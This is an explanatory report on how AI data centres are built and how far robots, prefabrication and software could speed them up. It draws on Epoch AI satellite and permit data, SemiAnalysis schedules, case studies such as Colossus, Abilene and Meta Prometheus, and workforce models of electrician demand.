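# Automating data-centre construction: how far it can go and what it would do to the growth of AI compute

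## How a data centre is built and what decides when it opens

A data centre is one or more buildings that house computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) differ from older ones mainly in how much power they use in a small space. An ordinary rack, the cabinet that holds a stack of servers, draws about 10 kilowatts (kW). A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws more than 100 kW, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites through satellite images and permits. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site operating in November 2026, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, could supply about 1,037 megawatts (MW) to its computers. For comparison, the city of San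 Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

The computing capacity available for AI, or "compute", grows only as fast as companies can build data centres, supply them with electricity and fill them with chips. Much of that work is still manual. At Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe is building a campus for OpenAI, the workforce peaked at over 9,000 people. Robots, factories and software could take over some of this labour. How much sooner a site would then open depends on what is delaying it, which is often something other than construction.

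### The layers of a data centre

*The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) divides a data centre into site, shell and systems. The article comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data and forecasts about the industry, and is the most detailed public account of how the work fits together.

The site is the land, where crews level the ground, dig trenches and lay foundations. This work has to be done on location. The shell is the structure, walls and roof. Builders can cast it in concrete on location, bolt it together from factory-cast panels, or put up a steel frame and hang insulated metal panels on it.

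The systems that fill the shell and the yard around it consist of the plant that supplies power and cooling and the halls where the computers stand. Electricity comes in at a substation. Transformers lower its voltage, and switchgear, a set of heavy breakers and switches, routes it through the building to overhead power rails that feed the racks. In an outage, batteries carry the load briefly while backup generators, usually diesel, start. Liquid absorbs heat as it runs through metal plates mounted on the chips. It passes that heat to a water loop, which carries it to chillers or evaporative towers outdoors.

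### The conventional schedule

Bontigui and colleagues estimate the following schedule for a single liquid-cooled hall in the United States with 50 MW of IT capacity (the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and losses).

| Phase | Work | Typical months |
|---|---|---|
| Groundworks | Levelling, trenches, foundations | 4–6 |
| Shell | Frame, walls, roof | 2.5–4.5 |
| Fit-out | Installing electrical and mechanical systems inside the shell | 7–11 |
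| Commissioning | Testing equipment, first singly and then all together | 3–8 |
| Whole build | Breaking ground to ready for computers | 18–24 |

The shortest durations for each phase add up to 16.5 months and the longest to 29.5. The midpoints, with 4.5 months for commissioning a single hall, add up to about 22. The eight-month commissioning periods are mostly for projects that hand over several halls in turn. The analysts are also somewhat inconsistent, since they use 16.7 months for a conventional hall in a narrower comparison in the same article. The schedule therefore gives a reasonable idea of each phase's share of the total time, but only a rough idea of dates.

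Some of the waiting is physical, because when crews cast a concrete frame in place, each pour has to reach about 75% of its design strength before the next can go on top. Fit-out is slow because it takes about 12,000 field hours (hours worked on site) per MW, or 600,000 for the hall, with around 300 skilled workers there at the peak. Electricians do more of this work than any other trade.

During commissioning, technicians inspect each unit on arrival, start it up alone, then test each whole system, such as the cooling loop. Finally, they run everything together and simulate failures, including a total blackout and restart. At large sites, the slowest step is connecting equipment to the building's control system and checking the data it sends. Every power unit, control panel and sensor needs wiring, an address and a name, and someone has to confirm that each of its data points reports correctly.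 A hall can have hundreds of power units, each with dozens to hundreds of data points.

Permitting takes another 12 to 13 months and, by the same estimate, cannot overlap with construction, so the whole project takes 30 to 35 months or more. "Build time" usually excludes permitting and means the months from breaking ground until the first hall is ready for computers. Developers who advertise much shorter times sometimes start counting at the first steel or at fit-out. Others cut testing, so faults it would have caught can appear during operation. Build times at the largest sites vary widely. When Epoch AI lacks better evidence, it assumes only 150 days from a finished roof to first operation.

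### The latest of three dates

A finished hall earns nothing without electricity and chips. A site opens on the latest of three dates: when the building is ready, when power is available and when the chips arrive. Bontigui and colleagues state this as a condition on their own estimates of what faster building is worth. In symbols, with B, P and C for the three dates,

opening date = max(B, P, C).

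Faster construction changes only B. If B is the last of the three dates, the data centre can open earlier by at most the gap between B and the later of the other two. Otherwise, the opening date stays the same. The example below uses invented dates, in months after breaking ground.

| Case | Building ready | Power available | Chips delivered | Site opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 20 | 26 | 22 | 26 |
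| Building four months faster | 16 | 26 | 22 | 26 |
| Original building, earlier power | 20 | 18 | 22 | 22 |
| Original building, earlier power and chips | 20 | 18 | 15 | 20 |
| All three earlier | 16 | 18 | 15 | 18 |

In the second row, the builder finishes four months sooner but the site opens on the same day, so the hall stands empty for ten months instead of six. Faster building brings the opening forward only when power and chips both come early. Even then, the four months saved bring it forward by only two, because power is now the last to arrive.

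Late power is a common problem. In October 2026 Business Insider reported that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, was keeping some new Nvidia racks in warehouses because some of its sites lacked the electricity to run them. AWS expected about $5 billion of these racks, with another $3 billion a month to follow. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* notes that this does not establish that all the incoming hardware is idle, and Amazon defended holding finished equipment close to its destination as good practice. The trade press uses the term "dark GPUs" for chips that a company owns but cannot use, after the graphics processing units that do most AI computing. Singh (2026), in *Explained*, attributes them chiefly to electricity shortages and the years it can take to build the supporting infrastructure.

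Developers respond by trying to get power sooner. At Abilene, Crusoe built a 300 MW gas plant to supplement a limited utility supply while it waited for more grid capacity (Saxena, 2026, *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink*). But in New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline meant for Oracle's Project Jupiter, and Oracle issued a force majeure notice to protect itself against the project's delay or cancellation, according to The Week's round-up *Data centers*.

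The developer TeraWulf instead chose a site that already had power. Its Lake Mariner campus in New York State is on the grounds of a closed coal plant and came with two high-voltage connections. When a reporter visited in May 2026, the first steel had gone up in January and the first hall was due to run by July, according to Computer Weekly's *Datacentre dive*. The visit was hosted by the equipment maker Schneider Electric, which had sold the site $290 million of equipment. The January-to-July timeline also leaves out the groundworks. Because the grid connection was already in place, faster building could bring the opening forward, which it could not do at a site still waiting for power.

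The three dates are not fully independent, because the last commissioning tests need the utility supply, generators and batteries all live on site. If the grid connection is late, some of the testing will be late too, and the site may open weeks after the power arrives.

### The critical path

The same logic applies within the construction schedule. The finishing date is set by the longest chain of dependent tasks, which project managers call the critical path. Shortening a task on that path brings the date forward until another chain becomes the longest, while shortening any other task only adds slack to the schedule.

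Switchgear and transformers, for example, can take 12 to 18 months to arrive after they are ordered. On the midpoints above, a conventional hall is ready for fit-out about 8.5 months after groundbreaking. If a developer orders switchgear only at groundbreaking, the finished shell will therefore stand empty for three to ten months, and faster bricklaying or wiring would not shorten that wait. Developers can avoid this by ordering early. The data-centre operator QTS keeps roughly 7 million square feet of warehouse space in Kansas for such equipment, so that it has stock available before a particular building needs it.

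Sources disagree about how often one late part stops a whole project. TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* cited a Bloomberg report that between a third and a half of the American sites planned for 2026 would be delayed or cancelled, partly because of component shortages. SemiAnalysis has rejected the claim that half of the capacity is cancelled. Its analysts think most of the shortages can be solved, with the exception of skilled labour, because electricians and pipefitters take a long time to train.

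### Robots, factories and software

"Automating construction" covers three different things, and each can reach different parts of the schedule.

On-site robots do the work of a construction crew, such as moving earth, drilling, lifting and pulling cable. They are the only way to automate groundworks, but they have to cope with mud, weather and a building that changes every day.

Prefabrication means making any part of the building elsewhere and delivering it ready to install. A module is a self-contained prefabricated unit, such as a wired power room that a crane sets in place. Prefabrication is suited to the shell and especially the fit-out, because a factory can wire the power rooms while crews are still pouring the foundations. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that it cuts build time by about a third. But moving work to a factory does not automate it unless machines also replace the workers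 on the line. Bontigui and colleagues cite average pay of $34 an hour for construction workers in the field and $33 in the factory, which suggests that people still do most of the factory work, and they attribute the labour savings mainly to higher output per hour.

Software handles the non-physical tasks of design, scheduling, documents and checks. Before anyone can order a power module, engineers must size the whole electrical system and study how it would behave in a fault, which takes a team more than two months. SemiAnalysis, which thanks Aran Industries for help with its article, reports that tools from Aran and similar companies reduce this to hours of computing and a review by one engineer. Software could also do much of the checking of data points during commissioning, though a person or a robot would still have to fix any miswired panels.

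Automating data-centre construction alone would not change when a utility completes a grid connection or a chip factory ships its product. Changing those dates would require automating the building of power plants, transformers and chip factories as well.

### Build time and build rate

Build time is how long one project takes, while build rate is the number of megawatts that a company, a country or the world completes in a year. Automation can improve one without improving the other.

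A company that completes 1,200 MW a year with a build time of 24 months has 2,400 MW under construction at any moment. If it cuts build time to 16 months and keeps 2,400 MW under way, it completes 1,800 MW a year. It can sustain that 50% increase only if labour and equipment keep pace. At 12,000 field hours per MW, fit-out alone would need 21.6 million hours a year instead of 14.4 million. If the company cannot find the extra workers, every site still opens eight months sooner, but this is a one-off gain because the yearly total stays at 1,200 MW. By contrast, a machine that halves the field hours per megawatt lets the same workforce complete more each year, even if no single project finishes sooner.

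Large companies add capacity faster mostly by working on many sites at once. Bontigui and colleagues credit AWS with adding almost 3.9 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) up to the end of 2025, nearly four times the capacity of the largest single AI site a year later. Big campuses also open one hall at a time, so the three-dates rule applies to each hall separately.

### From megawatts to compute

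The usual yardstick for AI compute is the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A standard Nvidia server holds eight of them and draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip. At that rate, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses this figure. *Compute at Scale* (2023) makes the same calculation and gives roughly 800 chips per MW.

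These numbers count servers only. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to include network switches and other computing equipment, and by a further 1.4 for cooling and electrical losses at peak. The 100,000 chips then need about 145 MW of IT capacity and just over 200 MW at the site boundary. The IT figure is fairly close to that of Colossus 1, the site Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents and an estimated 139 MW of IT capacity in September 2024. Published sizes can mislead because a "1 GW data centre" may have only about 700 MW for its computers if the gigawatt refers to the whole facility.

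Newer chips provide more computing power per megawatt. To add up different models, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which ignores differences in memory and networking. Colossus 2, a later site nearby, had about 946 MW of IT capacity in mid-2026, and Epoch AI expected it to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July. That is about 1,160 per MW, compared with 720 at Colossus 1. A 50 MW hall would hold the equivalent of 36,000 H100s at the older ratio and 58,000 at the newer one, so compute can grow faster than construction. The ratios are approximate because Epoch AI expects only 80% of its IT capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

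### What the money buys

Computing hardware accounts for most of the cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated $44 billion per GW of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. By December 2026, Epoch AI's *Methodology* gave $38 billion per GW of IT capacity, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. The change of unit accounts for nearly all of the difference, since dividing the older figures by 1.14 to convert them gives $38.6 billion, $26.3 billion and $12.3 billion.

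Other estimates of the total cost range more widely. In late 2025 the broker Bernstein estimated $35 billion per GW, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, cited $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein also gave physical infrastructure a larger share, about 42% of the cost of each installed rack. Foxconn, which assembles servers, put a site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems at up to $47 billion per GW, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

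For the 50 MW hall, the conventional building and its systems cost about $730 million on the SemiAnalysis figures, and an Nvidia cluster to fill it costs about $1.5 billion. If the cluster's cost is spread evenly over five years, it loses about $25 million in value a month, whether or not it is running. If the chips and power are ready and only the hall is late, the owner could spend about 3% more on the building for each month saved and break even, before counting any revenue from opening sooner.

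## Build times and capacity growth measured from satellite images, permits and company records

Developers often don't make clear when they broke ground or switched on a hall, but outsiders can work out many of these dates from satellite images and permits. The images show a large AI data centre's substation and its cooling equipment, which usually stands outdoors. Its diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit. Epoch AI has built a public database from this kind of evidence.

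### How Epoch AI dates and sizes a site

Epoch AI finds sites through announcements, news reports and other databases, and occasionally by accident. Its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in New Albany, Ohio, while looking for one of Meta's buildings in the same business park. After finding a site, they buy high-resolution satellite images, fill the gaps with free, coarser images that arrive about every three days, and search for permits and company statements.

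Epoch AI records three milestones for the largest campuses. The first is the start of construction, dated to when images or permits first show land clearing or building work. The second is first operation, dated to the earliest sign that the site is running or drawing power. The third is when total facility power, including cooling and electrical losses, reaches 1 GW.

The date of first operation is the hardest to determine, because fit-out happens indoors. If no filing or statement gives the date, Epoch AI uses its 150-day assumption, and allows more time if cooling or power equipment is still missing. This limits what can be learned about automation from the data, because a date calculated this way would stay the same even if a contractor halved the fit-out time.

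The default also looks short. For several buildings, Epoch AI's pages on individual sites give both a dated image of a finished roof and a later estimate of first operation based on other evidence. The gap was six to seven and a half months for two buildings in *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, eight months for one in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, and seven and a half months for one in *Meta Prometheus*. The true gaps may be longer, since crews could have finished a roof some time before the satellite passed over.

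To estimate how much power a site can use, Epoch AI works from the cooling equipment:

1. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit and count the units and their fans.
2. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, converts the number and size of the fans and the unit's footprint into cooling capacity.
3. They multiply this by the number of units and divide by an overhead, since the equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. The result is IT capacity.
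4. They multiply IT capacity by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, or 1.4 for other operators, to get total facility power.

At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. The model gave 210.5 MW of cooling for these towers, and the water flow listed in the building's permit converts to about 212 MW.

Other estimates could be much less accurate. The same unit removes more heat when its fans run faster, so actual capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. Where it had another capacity figure for comparison, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that figure. But the analysts had tuned the model on those same figures, so this is not an independent test. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. When the analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers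 at Microsoft's Wisconsin campus for evaporative towers, they got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

The method does not work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so Epoch AI relies on permits, chip counts and outside reporting for them. Chip counts are generally better evidence, but companies disclose them less often. At Abilene, six estimates of facility power ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

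### What the database leaves out

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, across 86 sites. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, so the database could plausibly be missing anywhere from about a fifth to more than two thirds of the world's AI compute. Most of the sites are in the United States. Sites below 100 MW are easy to overlook, and together they could hold many chips.

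The database has also grown quickly. In November 2025 it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the chips delivered worldwide. Growth in the total of its entries would therefore reflect both new construction and better searching.

The lack of data on failed projects is a more serious gap for anyone studying build times. Epoch AI adds a planned site only after construction has started, and only if it thinks the project has a significant chance of completion. The average build time covers only sites that opened, so it leaves out projects that stalled. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* includes a project that had barely begun at Lordstown, Ohio, where an image from February 2026 shows some cleared land but no large-scale data-centre construction. Other projects shrink, as when Crusoe cut its Goodnight campus in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four.

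Satellite images also seldom show why work slows. They show that construction paused on the second phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin campus in January 2025, but a shortage of electricians, a late transformer delivery and a change of plan would all look the same from above.

### Five campuses and the 1 GW mark

In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that five campuses would reach 1 GW of facility power during 2026. Its later site pages, including *Colossus 2*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and the three already named, give IT capacity at successive dates. The outcomes in the last column come from converting IT capacity to facility power with Epoch AI's usual ratios.

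| Campus | Construction start | First operation | Months between | Forecast for 1 GW | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | Feb 2024 | Jun 2025 | 16 | Jan 2026 | Reached about March |
| Colossus 2 (xAI), Tennessee | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | 8 | Feb 2026 | Reached by mid-June |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Apr 2023 | Oct 2025 | 30 | Mar 2026 | Not reached |
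| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | Apr 2022 | Sep 2025 | 41 | May 2026 | Not reached |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | Sep 2025 | 16 | Jul 2026 | Probably reached in November |

New Carlisle had 910 MW of IT capacity in March 2026, or about 1,090 MW for the whole facility, 25 months after land clearing began. Colossus 2 grew from 490 MW of IT capacity in April to 946 MW in mid-June, about 15 months after work started. xAI had projected 12 months. By the end of November, Epoch AI put it at 1,246 MW, which made it the largest site by power, ahead of New Carlisle.

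The figures for Abilene are less certain. Oracle, which owns the chips there, said in September that six of the eight buildings had been handed over to its customer. At 147 MW each, that is about 880 MW of facility power. Oracle had given no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI dates them to 1 November by comparing one of them in March with an earlier building at the same stage of construction.

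Fairwater Atlanta has 636 MW of IT capacity, or 760 to 890 MW for the whole facility, and Epoch AI projects no further growth. The site was borderline in the original forecast. The last two Microsoft buildings there opened in June instead of March, but the site fell short mainly because it was smaller than expected. The developer, QTS, is building two more shells on the campus, and Epoch AI does not know who the tenant will be.

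Prometheus is late, fairly clearly because of a lack of power. The campus combines conventional buildings, rented halls and large weatherproof tents, and many of the tents were finished before they had electricity. On 31 August 2026, an infrared drone video showed warm roof vents on four of the six tents in one group, while the gas plant next to them was running at about 69% of its rated capacity. Twelve more tents to the north looked complete but had no working power plant. Epoch AI expected six of these to start by the end of November, when it estimated the campus would have 676 MW of IT capacity. The other six may not get their plant until the third quarter of 2028, almost two years after the tents were ready. Facility power would pass 1 GW between January and July 2027, depending on the ratio used for cooling and losses, and putting up the tents faster would not have brought that date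 forward.

The range from 8 to 41 months is a poor measure of how quickly each company builds, because the counts start at different points. The count for Prometheus starts in 2022 with its oldest conventional buildings, whereas xAI started Colossus 2 beside an existing warehouse. Fairwater Atlanta would look even slower if the count began in August 2022, when QTS unveiled the project, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025). New Carlisle looks faster than it was if the count begins at the reported start of construction. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reported that construction began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Satellite images show land clearing seven months before that start date, and Epoch AI puts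 first operation at June 2025.

New Carlisle and Abilene better show how long it takes to build on open land. Each took about 16 months to first operation, somewhat less than the 18 to 24 months that Bontigui and colleagues give for a conventional 50 MW hall. Epoch AI's 16-month figure also includes installing the computers, which the 18 to 24 months does not. New Carlisle was this fast even though it opened with nearly 400 MW of IT capacity in seven buildings. Amazon put up many similar buildings at once.

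After opening, New Carlisle added about 40 MW of IT capacity a month, Abilene 55 and Colossus 2 about 75, equivalent to finishing a 50 MW hall every three to five weeks. Colossus 2 still grew much more slowly than analysts had thought possible. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* relayed a 2025 SemiAnalysis report that the site already had 200 MW running after six months and could reach a gigawatt about three months later. Epoch AI's image from that September shows enough chillers for 200 MW, but the gas turbines were not yet fully connected. The site still had only 239 MW of IT capacity the following January.

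### Colossus 1

The best-known example of fast construction is the first Colossus, also in Memphis. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says the site was built in 122 days, compared with the 24 months the company had been told to expect, and that doubling it to 200,000 chips took another 92 days. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives a similar initial build time from outside observation, with work visible on 24 April 2024 and 100,000 H100s at the site by 2 September, 131 days later.

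xAI saved much of the time by reusing a building, an empty former Electrolux appliance factory. This let it skip most of the groundworks and the shell, which take 6.5 to 10.5 months on a conventional schedule. The factory already had a modest industrial power supply, of 15 MW according to R&D World or 8 MW according to the newsletter *The Factory That Changed Everything*. If the property was bought in December 2023, as the newsletter reports, some preparation may have taken place before the 122 days began.

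xAI rented what it could not get installed in time. It leased generators and, according to R&D World, a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. Only four projects could do this at once before the country ran out. While the generators ran, xAI built its own substation, which the newsletter says took 97 days and cost $24 million. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs the regional grid, approved a 150 MW supply only in November 2024, two months after the site had its first 100,000 chips. In January 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that this supply was still not online.

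xAI got some of the usual approvals quickly and went without others. Fortune (2024) described alarm in Memphis at how hastily city officials had agreed to the project. xAI ran gas turbines without air permits on the grounds that they were portable. The county regulated only generators that stayed in one place for more than 364 days. The US Environmental Protection Agency ruled in January 2026 that large turbines need permits even for temporary use, according to Wikipedia's *Colossus (supercomputer)*.

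xAI postponed other work until after the opening. In September 2025 it was replacing the chillers with permanent cooling towers, and Epoch AI's estimate of the site's IT capacity fell from 340 MW to 268 MW for about two months. By February 2026 the towers had fully replaced the chillers and the third substation was connected. That was nearly 22 months after construction started, close to the 24 months xAI had rejected. By then, however, the site had more than twice its original capacity.

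There are no reports of robots being used to build Colossus 1. The nearest thing to automation was the use of standardised racks, which Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* lists among the features of the company's approach. Colossus 1 is good evidence that a determined owner can open a site in four months by finding an empty building, renting equipment and not waiting for grid power, but it is weak evidence of how much machines could speed up the construction of a new data centre.

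### A Chinese site

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia went up more slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that land clearing began in October 2023 and that the first building was running 20 months later, with 42 MW of IT capacity. By August 2026, 34 months after clearing began, three buildings had a combined capacity of 170 MW. Buildings there have taken about two years on average from the start of shell construction to full operation. Because there were few company statements, the analysts looked for signs of activity such as water vapour above the cooling towers, streaks of colour from fan blades moving while the image was taken, and parked cars.

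Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity that Colossus 2 had in mid-2026. Construction explains only part of the gap. Colossus 2 had 5.6 times as much power, and its Nvidia chips provided about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt as Horinger's Huawei chips.

China may well be able to build much faster than this where it has the chips, but these records do not show whether it can. A company that is short of chips has little reason to finish its data halls quickly, and about a quarter of the rack space in the Horinger area is reportedly unoccupied. The database also includes a larger Chinese site, Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei, which had an estimated 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, compared with 81,000 at Horinger in August.

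### How fast capacity is growing

Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center* for Epoch AI, found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. The record for IT power has doubled only every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth of about 2.3 times a year.

Computing capacity grew faster than power because chips improved as sites grew. Counted in doublings, about 70% of the growth in capacity came from more power and 30% from better chips. The split was almost the same in earlier years, when the largest sites were much smaller. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, while Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* gives 13 months for their power.

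At the end of November 2026, New Carlisle ranked second by power but third by computing capacity, behind Abilene, because its Amazon Trainium2 chips do less computing per megawatt than Abilene's Nvidia chips.

Figures for individual sites are less reliable than the trend. Epoch AI's June 2026 series showed Prometheus becoming the largest site in May, with 760,000 H100-equivalents, but its October page puts the site at only 419,000 at that time. Even with this revision, capacity at the largest site grew from 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 1.475 million at Colossus 2 at the end of November 2026. That is 3.9 doublings in 27 months, or a doubling about every seven months.

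There is some choice in what counts as one site. Epoch AI usually groups buildings less than 10 km apart as one site. The industry newsletter *Data Centers 2026* describes a different ranking, in which Google's clusters of campuses around Omaha and Columbus take the top two places.

The next few records may come more slowly. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that the Louisiana site will reach 4.1 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2028. If it is the largest site by then, the capacity of the largest site will have doubled about every ten months since November 2026. Plans for early 2028 could still change in either direction, and the delays at the 2026 sites suggest some will slip.

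A record at one site is also a poor guide to the world's total compute, since a company could set a record just by moving chips from ten campuses to one. In October 2025 the largest site, Fairwater Atlanta, held less than 3% of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered.

Epoch AI estimates total AI compute capacity by a separate method, using chip sales estimated from financial reports and analysts' figures. Its most recent result, summarised in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), is that capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The seven-month doubling time happens to match that of the largest site. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* adds that the chips delivered by January 2026 needed more than 10 GW of power.

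Because this series counts sales, it includes chips that are still in warehouses. When Epoch AI estimates which chips a site contains, it assumes that they start running one quarter after they are sold. If total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a one-quarter lag means that about 26% of the AI computing capacity ever sold is not yet running. With a two-quarter lag, the share would be about 45%.

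## Workforce surveys and models: how far labour limits building

Labour-saving machines raise the build rate only where builders cannot hire enough people. Satellite images can show that work on a site has slowed, but seldom whether the builder was short of electricians, so the evidence on labour shortages comes from labour models, contractor surveys and wages. Nearly all of it is American, and much of it comes from companies that sell labour data or associations that represent builders.

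### The CSIS model

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published an unusually open model of the workers that AI construction would need, *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*. It begins with three scenarios for American investment up to 2030, each modelled on an earlier boom. In the low case, investment peaks in 2025 and then falls, as it did after the dot-com boom. In the middle case, it surges until 2028 and then levels off, as spending on personal computers did in the 1980s. In the high case, the surge continues through 2030 and beyond, on the scale of electrification and steel in the late nineteenth century.

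The model then multiplies new capacity by 5 person-years of on-site labour per MW of data centre, 6 per MW of power generation and 0.05 per MW of transmission. The country would need about 63,000 more skilled workers in the low case, over 100,000 in the middle case and over 140,000 in the high case, on top of normal growth in the trades.

The high case assumes about 50 GW of new generating capacity by 2030. If data centres grow by the same amount, the coefficients give about 550,000 person-years of work, or 110,000 workers a year for five years, which roughly matches the published result. More than half of that labour goes into power plants, so robots that built only data centres would leave most of the demand for workers, at least where new sites need new power plants.

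CSIS first projected 80 GW, then cut this to 50 GW because AI chips are in use only about 60% of the time. It argues partly that idle chips raise costs and so slow investment. But crews have to wire a hall for its full load however much the chips are used, and 80 GW would require 60% more labour than 50 GW.

### Why the electrician figures differ

CSIS puts electrical work at about 1,800 electrician-hours per MW. Bontigui and colleagues imply at least twice that. They estimate that fit-out takes 12,000 field hours per MW and that electricians do 30–40% of all construction hours. Applying that share to fit-out alone gives 3,600–4,800 electrician-hours per MW, and their assumptions imply a higher total because construction also includes groundworks and the shell.

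Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from electricians' share of total hours, which differs by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2, while total hours differ by a factor of only 1.2. CSIS treats 1,800 hours as 0.9 person-years, so its total of 5 person-years is 10,000 hours, of which electricians work 18%. CSIS took its mix of trades from federal statistics on firms that construct non-residential buildings. Those firms usually hire separate electrical contractors, whose staff are counted in a different category, so the statistics probably undercount electricians. Some of the remaining gap may come from units. If CSIS's megawatts refer to the whole facility, its 1,800 electrician hours per MW become about 2,200–2,500 per MW of IT capacity.

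A third estimate suggests that CSIS's total is also too low. YazdanPanah (2026), in *The Real Bottleneck for Data Centers Isn't Power, It's People*, assumed 1.1 million hours for a 64 MW building, or about 17,200 per MW. This figure covers the whole build, so it is compatible with 12,000 hours for fit-out alone. The article comes from Chmura, which sells labour-market data.

| | CSIS | Bontigui and colleagues | YazdanPanah |
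|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | All on-site work | Fit-out | Whole build |
| Hours per MW | 10,000 | 12,000 | 17,200 |
| Electrician-hours per MW | 1,800 | 3,600–4,800 | Not given |
| Workers for 10 GW a year | 50,000 | 60,000 | 86,000 |
| Electricians for 10 GW a year | 9,000 | 18,000–24,000 | Not given |

The last two rows assume that each person works 2,000 hours a year. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 600,000 hours over a fit-out of 7 to 11 months implies an average of about 330 to 510 full-time workers, but its analysts put the peak at around 300. Either crews work long weeks or the estimate of hours is somewhat high.

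Abilene offers a rough check. Rosendin, the electrical contractor there, had about 1,800 craft workers on the project at its peak, according to its president in the trade-magazine article *Crusoe Energy's West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration* (Bernstein, 2026). The first two phases total 830 MW, and Rosendin's work on them lasted about 27 months if Epoch AI's date for the last building is right. In Chmura's model, the average workforce is 42% of the peak. At that ratio, Rosendin's crew would have worked about 3.4 million hours, or 4,100 per MW. The average crew would have to be less than a fifth of the peak to match the CSIS figure.

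Some of Rosendin's 1,800 workers may have been on a later phase, which would make the estimate of 4,100 hours per MW too high. But Rosendin also built 60% of the electrical infrastructure off site, so a conventional project would have needed more electricians in the field. Rosendin's crew was only about a fifth of Abilene's peak workforce of more than 9,000, which is close to the electricians' share in the CSIS estimate. The same method gives about 20,500 hours per MW for all trades, roughly double the CSIS total, though the Abilene workforce may include people building the gas plant. The higher electrician figure looks more realistic, but the reason for the gap is not entirely clear.

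### What 10 GW a year would take

Ten gigawatts a year is about the average pace in CSIS's high case. KSAT's *Data center boom strains Texas homebuilders' need for electricians* (2026) reports that Texas employs about 71,000 electricians. Building 10 GW a year would occupy the equivalent of 13% of them by the CSIS coefficient, or 25–34% by the SemiAnalysis figures. Either number looks manageable nationally, since federal forecasters expect about 81,000 openings for electricians each year. However, the extra AI work would add to those openings, and each further 10 GW a year would need as many electricians again.

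The work is also unevenly spread. A SemiAnalysis model compares demand for each trade with the workers within reach of each state, allowing for other states drawing on the same people. It projects a shortage of electricians from 2027, worst in places such as Texas and Ohio. Bontigui and colleagues say this projection holds labour per gigawatt roughly constant and leaves out the hours that builders are moving into factories. The forecast, which SemiAnalysis sells, describes what would happen if the industry did not adapt.

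Labour shortages also vary over the course of a project. YazdanPanah tested the 64 MW building against a typical Midwestern labour market, counting a trade as scarce if it had fewer than 50 potential candidates per opening. With an average crew of about 300, only structural ironworkers and insulation workers were scarce. At the peak of 750, electricians, pipefitters and several other trades were scarce as well. Site selectors use this threshold, but it is cautious, so a region could fail the test and still staff the job.

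### What contractors report

The largest recent survey is AGC and NCCER's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), which received 1,830 responses in July and August 2026. The Associated General Contractors of America (AGC) represents construction firms, and NCCER is a construction education organisation. Of the firms with openings for electricians, 81% said these were hard to fill. The figure was 79% for mechanics and 76% for concrete workers, so contractors report almost as much trouble hiring for trades that are much less specific to data centres.

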